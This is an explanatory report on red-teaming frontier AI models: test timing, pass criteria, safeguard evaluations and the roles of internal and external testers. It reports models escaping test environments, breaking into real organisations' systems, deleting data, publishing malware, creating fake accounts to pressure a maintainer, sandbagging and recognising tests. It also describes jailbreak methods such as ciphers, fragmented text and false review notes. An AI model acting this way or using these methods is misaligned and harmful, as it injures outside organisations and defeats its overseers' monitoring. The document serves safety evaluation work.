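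The case for earlier testing is strongest when the risk is that a model will act on its own or be stolen. A demanding test at release still makes sense for a model that might help novices make weapons, because most of the people the developer is worried about gain access only then.

### The July 2026 incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

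Apollo Research points out that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it happened much earlier in development. But the models escaped during a cybersecurity evaluation. Running the same tests earlier is therefore not enough, because an early capability test can itself endanger outsiders if the test environment is not secure.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth. All four took place in exercises by the same outside partner, in which the model had to break into a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

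| Claude model | Outcome | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read one person's personal information | The run reached its usage limit; the model had tried to give up eight times |
| Opus 4.7 | Reached several hundred rows of a real company's data and deleted records | The model recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason |
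| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | The model kept maintaining that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | The model stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, by which time three other models had done similar things. The test had produced evidence of dangerous behaviour early enough to be useful. A company that tests early also needs to review the results before it gives the model, or the next one, more freedom. Anthropic has since searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

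Anthropic also acknowledged in September that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits, but it has now added one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models took such action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

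Anthropic also revised its first explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they weren't in one and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic had also been encouraged by the research model's decision to stop, but when researchers reran that model from earlier points in the incident, it continued the attack in most cases. A single run in which a model behaves well is weak evidence, at whatever stage the developer tests it.

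UK AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July, during a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm had resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. In its own October assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

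Anthropic had released Fable 5, the safeguarded version of the same model, the month before. UK AISI therefore found serious misbehaviour in a finished model that had already been through Anthropic's checks. This is a reason to keep testing after release, and it shows that late tests can be informative if they put the model in the right situation.

In all of Anthropic's incidents, the models ran without the cyber safeguards its public products have. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. A red team testing Fable 5 as customers receive it could have concluded, correctly, that users would have trouble getting it to do such things. But that result would have been little help in predicting what the same model would do in a test environment without the classifiers. Developers therefore need to test a model under the conditions of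 each stage, including stages where staff or evaluators remove its protections.

Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and this misled them. Anthropic also requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

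### How often to test

The usual reply to METR's argument is that developers cannot thoroughly test every checkpoint. A training run can produce many, and most never leave the research team. Early checkpoints are also less capable, so a poor score on a weapons test at that stage is weak evidence about the finished model.

Anthropic's experience supports this reply. Its first policy called for comprehensive assessments at least every three months, which forced teams to run evaluations frequently instead of improving their methods or testing more thoroughly. In 2024 the company changed the interval to six months' worth of improvements made after initial training.

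As a compromise, UK AISI suggests that developers test when something has increased the risk. They would test when a model beats the previous best results on general benchmarks, even if it is still in training, when they make a significant update, such as adding a tool or a fine-tuning service, and when an outside advance lets people get more out of an existing model. A developer following this approach could skip most checkpoints but might have to retest a product it had not changed.

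Even if early models are less capable, they can still do damage because poorly protected targets are common on the internet. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the models used basic techniques and did not need to find complex vulnerabilities. The research model was also about as capable as Mythos 5, although no customer was using it.

Discovering problems late also disrupts a company's other work. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company later moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. It also moved researchers who normally work on pretraining, the first phase of building a model, to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features,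 and the reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old work.

METR doesn't propose testing every checkpoint, but its minimum is a test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. That seems a reasonable firm condition. A checkpoint that is about to get access to the company's code and the internet needs a month of red-teaming, even if it will never go on sale, but one that three researchers run for an hour on a closed system does not. Outside evaluators may help with this testing as they gain access to earlier stages of development. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot that the organization began at OpenAI in November 2026, which covers training, evaluations and internal deployment.

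### Delays that developers chose

Anthropic has held back or restricted several models in 2026, mostly without a policy requiring it to. It kept its Mythos-class models from general access until June. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* recounts that the company had judged Mythos 5 without safeguards too great a cyber risk to release publicly. It then released Fable 5 with extra safeguards, but the US government soon restricted it.

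The scaling policy did not require Anthropic to keep Mythos from the public, because it had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic still treated the release as conditional, since it judged the model's abilities too dangerous for the public until the safeguards improved. Without a rule for this case, the company could decide for itself when they had improved enough.

In November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This is the clearest public example of Anthropic delaying releases because it had found its safeguards inadequate. It suggests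 that a commercial developer will sometimes accept such a delay, which was uncertain when Anthropic dropped its red-teaming requirement.

The pause was also Anthropic's choice. Its policy requires classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, whereas the standard Amodei described depends on what the company believes newer models need. Appendix A of the policy could require a delay in certain competitive situations, but Amodei presented Anthropic's actions as "voluntary and unilateral". The company can therefore end the pause when it is satisfied with the classifiers, or for any other reason, without breaking a promise.

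Anthropic also voluntarily put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and Amodei said that the delay could last longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. Johnson describes this as a delay to release, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, correctly identifies it as a training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

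Anthropic has also adopted two measures for internal use that its current policy did not require. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring and controls. It will also experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more capable. Previously, it had committed only to publishing its analysis of certain internal models, with no minimum wait before using them.

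The 14-day wait is the part of the policy closest to what METR asked for in 2025, because it gives testers some time with a model before the model helps build its successor. Whether two weeks is long enough depends on what the testers do in that time. Some outside assessments before release have taken more than 20 working days, and the break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months. A fixed wait is useful if, at the end of it, someone reviews the evidence and decides whether the model is ready. If the model can start work automatically on the fifteenth day, Anthropic will have delayed its research without making that research depend on the test results.

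## What counts as passing

A developer that waits for red-team results before releasing a model has to decide which results are good enough. Even if the red team finds nothing, an attacker with more time or a different idea may still succeed. Two simple calculations show how much a clean result can miss.

### Illustration 1: 300 failed attempts

If a red team tries 300 times to get a model's help with a weapon and fails every time, the 95 percent upper bound on its chance of success is about 1 percent per attempt. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. If that chance were 1 percent, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, and a higher chance would make it even lower. The rule of three gives the same bound by dividing 3 by the number of failed attempts.

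Attackers can keep trying after the release. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. The 300 failures are therefore compatible both with a model that nobody can break and with one that somebody will almost certainly break within 500 attempts. The red team would need about 29,000 failures in a row to show, with the same confidence, that 500 later attempts had at most a 5 percent chance of producing a success. For a million later attempts, it would need about 58 million.

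The same arithmetic applies to a defence that usually works. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the attacks in an automated prompt-injection test. If an attacker had a 0.21 percent chance of success on each of 500 independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 65 percent of the time. OpenAI also reports some results more usefully, as the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts against Astra, compared with 27 percent against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

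### Illustration 2: two teams compare their lists

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake, can in principle estimate how many flaws in a model red teams have missed. Ecologists mark the fish they catch, release them and count the marked fish in a second catch. Similarly, suppose one red team finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it found half of the other flaws too, its 15 flaws are half of the total, which is therefore 30 (20 × 15 / 10). Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so an estimated 5 remain.

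Now suppose there are still 30 flaws, but the teams use similar methods and 14 flaws appear on both lists. The estimate falls to 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21. Since the teams have found 21 different flaws, almost none seem to remain, but there are really 9. The more similar the teams are, the fewer different flaws they find together and the more reassuring the estimate becomes. The estimate can also be too high. If the teams had divided the topics between them and had only 5 findings in common, it would be 60.

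### Why real attackers don't fit the calculations

The first illustration assumes independent attempts with a constant chance of success. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their chances can improve. They can also choose the product or subject with the weakest protection, where the red team may have spent little time. They also share what they find, and once somebody posts a working jailbreak, others can use it without luck or skill. The failure rate of earlier attempts is then a poor guide to how later ones will go.

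The second illustration assumes a fixed number of flaws, all equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total. The remaining flaws are harder to find, but a patient attacker with unusual skills may find them. Flaws are also hard to count, because twenty different wordings may exploit a single weakness, and the number of weaknesses can change whenever the developer patches a classifier or gives the model a new tool.

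Some of the differences between testers and real attackers favour the developer. Hired experts are usually more skilled than the novices that many weapons thresholds concern, and they don't risk losing their accounts or attracting the police. Three hundred failures by experts may therefore be stronger evidence that novices would fail than the calculation implies. But nobody can tell this from the number alone, so a report of a clean result needs to include who the testers were, what access they had and how long they spent.

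A clean result also applies only to the situation tested. OpenAI gave Astra very difficult hacking exercises and planted easier, off-limits targets nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those targets in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI cautioned that this did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world. UK AISI put Astra in a different simulation, a hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs.

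### Four kinds of pass criterion

Developers and evaluators use four main kinds of pass criterion, which differ in how they treat a successful attack.

| Criterion | What testers report | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No success within a set effort | Whether anyone succeeded in the time allowed | Easy to check | The developer chooses the effort |
| Cost to the attacker | Hours, money or attempts needed for a success | Allows comparison between models | Somebody must decide how much is enough |
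| No universal jailbreak | Whether one method worked on a whole list of harmful requests | Suits projects that need many answers | Misses attackers who need only one |
| Written case | Estimated risk, given red-teaming, monitoring and repair together | Shows what the decision depends on | Relies on experts' guesses |

Anthropic's 2023 condition was close to the first kind. Outsiders could check such a rule if the company published its records. But a developer can make the rule too easy to pass by requiring little effort from the red team, or too strict by ignoring how quickly monitoring would catch an attacker.

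When testers measure how much time and other resources an attack takes, they keep going until they succeed and then report the total. OpenAI's "success per resources" is a measure of this kind. The developer can compare that total with earlier ones, and a team that runs out of time has still established a minimum for its own methods. It is hard to decide how much is enough, because ten hours of work might deter a casual attacker but won't deter someone who has already spent a year on a weapon.

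The third criterion focuses on universal jailbreaks, which would help most with a long project. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the term only to methods that get the same answers as unrestricted access would. Somebody making a weapon would need answers to many questions, and finding a new trick for each would take far longer than reusing one. The criterion is less suitable where a single answer could do great harm. It also depends on how many questions testers require a method to work on. One that works on seven out of ten may not count as universal, even though those seven answers might be enough to make the weapon.

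### How long safeguards have held

Anthropic ran the best-known test of the universal-jailbreak criterion in its work on Constitutional Classifiers. It offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that made a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But this prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version.

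In February 2025 the company opened this version to the public for about a week and challenged participants to get it to answer eight questions. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The practical version may have been weaker than the prototype, but the results are also compatible with the two being equally strong. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in the bounty's 3,000 hours gives an upper bound of about one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, testers would find between three and four in 3,700 hours on average, so the single one found in the public demonstration a few weeks later should not have been a great surprise.

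Anthropic described a successor in January 2026. It added about 1 percent to the compute needed to run the model, compared with nearly 24 percent for the 2025 version, and refused 0.05 percent of requests in ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of red-teaming and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. That result sets an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, which is looser than the bound from the first bounty because the testers spent less time. The absence of a universal jailbreak in both tests can't alone show which system is stronger.

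Government testers have had more success. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards. None of those systems would have passed if release had strictly required that the institute find no universal jailbreak.

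The time UK AISI needed to jailbreak models had nevertheless risen sharply. For one model, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that gave access to forbidden biological information. For another model, released six months later, getting such information took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. The extra hours help most if the developer notices the attempt in that time or fixes the weakness soon afterwards.

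Protection is also uneven. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to break, while others took about five hours. The strongest protection covers a few subjects, especially biological weapons, and the same model can be much easier to break on other subjects, so a result for one subject can't support a claim about the whole product. Protection also doesn't automatically improve as models become more capable. AISI found almost no correlation between the two across models in a public competition, and attributed the differences mainly to how much work developers had put into their defences.

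Developers' own figures are usually refusal rates on stored attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can favour the newer model because, as OpenAI acknowledges, attacker models wrote the prompts for the fixed tests in Astra's system card to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in Astra's training. It ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the finished product, so the results measure only one layer of defence.

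### A written case for release

If a skilled enough team can break any model, a developer has to show that the breaks it expects won't lead to a disaster, which it can do in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In one, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. In the other, which is needed once the model has that ability, the developer bases the argument on its safeguards.

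The UK AI Security Institute has done much of the work on this second kind. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are meant to stop, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that third parties either gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's evidence.

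The five steps don't specify how many hours of resistance are enough. Three months later, Clymer and colleagues, who included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, worked out an example for an imaginary developer. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that setting thresholds for measured effectiveness lets a developer make its release decisions transparently.

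In the example, specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents one way to cause a disaster. Red-teamers try to get the model to fulfil them despite its safeguards, and graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from a model without safeguards). The developer then plots how many requests each tester got the model to fulfil against the time spent.

The developer treats account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to test anything else. It leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their time. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by testing how hard it is to get a new account.

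The next step converts attackers' time into risk. The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts to cause the disaster, and *D* is the expected damage if one succeeds. The function *f(t)* describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is their chance of success after spending time *t*. The developer calculates R for a world without its model and for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the risk the release would add, and the model passes if this is below a threshold.

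Safeguards reduce the risk by making the same progress take longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice using an unguarded model would need 20 days and 100 answers for a 10 percent chance of success. If the red-team results imply that getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 80 days, the novice needs 100 days for the same chance. If half of all novices would persist for 20 days but only one in fifty would persist for 100, the safeguards cut the share who reach that 10 percent chance from half to one in fifty.

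In the final part, the red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to correct the deployment within a month of finding that the risk is heading above the threshold, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak appeared and stayed available. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices needed time to make use of the model's answers, so a one-month deadline for repairs was short enough.

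Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also combined red-teaming with monitoring and rapid repair, but it included no calculation like the one by Clymer and colleagues. It set no pass mark for the red-teaming itself, and such a calculation is one way to derive one.

A written case is the most realistic of the four criteria because it allows for the breaks that UK AISI keeps finding. Its weakness is its inputs. Nobody has good data on how many people would try to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, or on how soon they would give up, so the developer has to survey experts. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Developers can choose cautious values, but overly cautious ones will raise false alarms and burden safe products. The approach also fails for harms that an attacker could achieve in a few days,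 because a repair that took a month would come too late. A company could also adjust its guesses until the total fell below the threshold, so outsiders need to see the values it used.

### When testers get too little out of a model

If capability tests underrate a model, the red-teaming condition may never apply to it. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, but judged that the risk of having substantially underrated its models was low. Later results from other testers show that leaving out such techniques can have a considerable effect.

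The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and software tools it gave to one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The institute's best setup could also match an ordinary setup's results while using about 13 percent as much text. In summer 2026, the institute also reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast the field appears to be advancing.

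Refusals can also hide a model's abilities. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed at different stages of creating a biological threat. Experts scored 80 percent, which OpenAI uses as a warning level. Astra scored 63 percent, but it had refused many questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. The adjusted figure is deliberately pessimistic, since Astra would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. But a developer that relied on the first score could have mistaken good safety training for a lack of dangerous knowledge.

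The best way to avoid underestimating a model is to put as much effort into testing it as a capable attacker would, as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required. The policy also called for informal forecasts of how much results might improve before the next round of tests. Evaluators can raise the computing budget until scores level off. If scores are still rising when the money runs out, the last score understates what the model can do. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound. A developer that sees its results this way can't treat a score just under a threshold as a pass.

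### When the model recognises the test

Bengio and colleagues had warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use. In 2026 Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra in six environments designed to reveal deception or sabotage. In 41.1 percent of samples at a very high reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 50.6 percent. These figures count only written statements, so the true rates of recognition may be higher.

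Astra behaved well in these tests. In one task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo Research concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and the testing period was short. Astra would have easily passed a criterion based only on misbehaviour.

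Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may take actions in a simulation that it would avoid in the real world. UK AISI raised this possibility about its tests of Astra, in which the model often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. But models have wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated, as in the incidents with Claude, so a developer can't dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was in a test.

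The concern with capability tests is that a model might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no case of a model reasoning about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, models noticed the test and acted differently. The search covered models up to 2025 and could detect only what they wrote down. In 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without being detected. There is still no sign that Astra does this unprompted, but if it did, the monitors could not be relied on to catch it.

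Whether a model can detect that it is being tested matters less for tests of safeguards against misuse. A separate classifier that screens requests for weapons has no obvious way to tell a red-teamer's jailbreak from a criminal's. The main model might refuse more firmly if it detects signs of a test, but the testers are mainly trying to overcome its refusals anyway.

One response is to make tests harder to recognise, but small clues can reveal them. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred who one of its human operators was.

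A more promising approach is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, restored each conversation to the point before the final response and had Astra continue from there. Another model simulated the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 9.6 percent of the tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, a far lower rate than in Apollo Research's environments. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown this awareness, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

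That is better evidence than a low rate of misbehaviour in an artificial scenario. But the comparison only shows that Astra is better than its predecessor, which may not be good enough, and the tasks came only from OpenAI's own staff. The simulation was also imperfect. When a judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

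Researchers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, which the model has less control over than its output. The UK AI Security Institute found that this worked well for small models that were deliberately underperforming, but less well for a larger model on a complicated task. For now, the most reliable check is probably to combine tests built from real work with monitoring of actual use. A pass criterion could also limit how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, so that a model that recognizes half of its tests can't pass based on those tests alone.

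### When new attacks appear

A result can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer whose model had passed testing by humans in January would have had good reason to test it again in March.

OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new models. This shows whether earlier fixes still work but can't reveal undiscovered weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to continue for months after release, following new methods online and buying jailbreaks on the black market if attackers could do the same. A well-designed bug bounty could do some of this work.

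How often the developer has to reconsider its decision matters as much as the original test. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. An annual review is reasonable for checking whether the safeguards still suit the threat, but a universal jailbreak could appear the day after one. A separate requirement to fix safeguards promptly was meant to deal with problems found between reviews. A release condition is more useful if it names the events that reopen the decision, such as a confirmed universal jailbreak or a repair that misses its deadline.

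## What internal and external red teams each contribute

Because new attacks keep appearing, a developer needs people to keep looking for them. These can be employees, contractors hired for a few weeks, or governments and members of the public invited to take part. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated system run by its own staff had found more severe jailbreaks than the participants in its bug bounties. If a company can do this alone, outsiders have to contribute something besides additional labor.

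### Who does the testing

| Tester | Main knowledge | Usual task | When it starts | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company red team | The model, its safeguards and their past failures | Capabilities, safeguards and behaviour | During development | Staff and executives |
| Paid contractors | A specialist subject, or skill at jailbreaking | Whatever the company assigns | Usually before a release | The company |
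| Specialist non-profits | One field in depth, such as deception or virology | Capabilities and behaviour | Often shortly before release, increasingly earlier | The company and often the public |
| Government institutes | National security and advanced methods of attack | Safeguards, capabilities and behaviour | Before release, and again afterwards | Their own government and the company |
| Bug-bounty participants | Varied, with little inside knowledge | Jailbreaks | Before or after release | The company |

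Anthropic has at least two internal groups. One studies what models can do in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems, and builds prototype defences, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. The other, the Safeguards Research Team, works on jailbreaks, automated red-teaming and monitoring. Anthropic set it up after building its Constitutional Classifiers. The team works closely with the staff who put safeguards into the product, so someone who finds a weakness can talk directly to the engineers who will fix it.

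Contractors provide skills that a company needs only occasionally. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts for the work it described in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), and it has since hired outside teams to attack its safeguards. The hiring company decides what contractors examine and usually whether anyone else sees the results.

The non-profits tend to specialise. METR studies whether models can act on their own and get around a company's oversight, while Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, writes tests of biological knowledge. According to its *2025 in Review*, its main project that year was the Virology Capabilities Test, which compares models with human experts. It has also written private biology benchmarks, whose questions models are less likely to have seen in training.

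UK AISI, a government institute, aims to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems. Its staff include specialists in attacking machine-learning models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both tested safeguards that were still in development.

Bounty hunters get less help. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants free access to the latest model, with its current classifiers, and a set of harmful biology questions. They can report a jailbreak at any time, and Anthropic mainly wants universal ones that get detailed answers. In an earlier round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, participants attacked classifiers that Anthropic had not yet deployed publicly. After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic also began accepting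 reports of cyber jailbreaks from security researchers.

### How testers divided the work on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how internal and external teams can divide the testing. OpenAI did most of it itself. It measured the model's biological knowledge, ran stored jailbreaks against it, and had it finish tasks taken from OpenAI employees' work. Outsiders would have needed the company's internal records to run that last test. Gray Swan tested resistance to prompt injection, Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, and UK AISI examined how the model behaved in a simulated hacking exercise.

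The external teams had much less time and material than the internal ones. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days. Yet one external team, UK AISI, produced one of the least flattering findings. At maximum effort, Astra had not seriously attacked the off-limits targets in OpenAI's own hacking exercises, but it did attack outside targets in some of UK AISI's runs. The exercises were too different for one result to refute the other, but each team can test only the situations it thinks of, and UK AISI thought of a different one.

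Outsiders played a larger part in attacking the safeguards of ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, describes internal tests that include a set of long, difficult conversations modelled on real use and graded by other models. Outside testers tried to break the product, and 16 submissions in the biology tests exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*. The non-profit FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the product and found only three partial vulnerabilities.

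FAR.AI still objected that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model as it reasoned and used tools, so an attacker who defeated the monitoring might face few other defenses. This criticism was probably more useful to OpenAI than the count of vulnerabilities, which would have seemed encouraging on its own.

### The advantages of working inside

Supporters of internal red-teaming argue that a company's own staff know the system best. Anthropic's experience with government testers supports this. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the testers its safeguard designs, a list of known weaknesses and the classifiers' scores during testing. It also gave them versions of its models with different levels of protection, including none. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt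 it to get past one defence after another. Anthropic found that this deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries.

But outside testers made these discoveries. Knowledge of the system clearly helps, and a company can share it with outsiders, so insiders have this advantage only over those whom the company chooses to tell less.

Internal teams are better suited to continuous work. In November 2026, Anthropic published an account of Anvil, its automated red-teaming system. Staff used Anvil, among other things, to improve the classifiers that stop people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on the account. They turned earlier attacks into a standard set of 79 sessions, which cut the time to check a new version from about a day to three hours. As the classifiers improved, the number of requests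 Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded rose from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5.

In real use, the success rate of attempts to extract Fable 5.1's reasoning also fell, from 33.8 percent to zero. Anthropic made other changes over the same period, so Anvil does not explain the whole fall. But engineers who revise a classifier every few days need an attacker who is available just as often, and a team hired for three weeks before a launch can't meet that need.

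The other common argument for keeping testing under the company's control is secrecy. A successful red team may end up with instructions for a weapon, and in 2023 Anthropic reasoned that it should share such findings only with trusted partners. That is sensible, but company control does not by itself keep testing secret. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that roughly 50,000 contractors had had about 133 million exchanges with its models while the biological filters were off, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

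Anthropic had left outside vendors to vet these contractors, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations at the time. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. The need for secrecy is therefore a reason to use few testers and vet them well, whoever employs them.

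Outside testing also creates security risks. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 began in a partner's misconfigured test environment. Each new partner gives a developer more computers and people to check.

### Flaws that government testers found

The best evidence for outside testing is that it has found weaknesses the companies missed. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described what British and American government testers had found in their products, including previously unknown vulnerabilities and methods of attack, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.

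At Anthropic, the testers attacked several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers before and after deployment. They found they could get material past an early classifier with a false note that a person had already reviewed it. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and broke dangerous text into pieces that looked harmless in a longer passage. They built an automated system that refined a weak universal jailbreak until it worked well.

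Anthropic could patch some of these problems, but one universal jailbreak exposed a weakness in how the safeguards fitted together. The company restructured them to deal with the whole class of attack. Engineers needed to see how the attack worked, and probably to discuss it with the people who had devised it. A benchmark score would not have given them this information. Anthropic and the government teams were in contact every day during critical periods.

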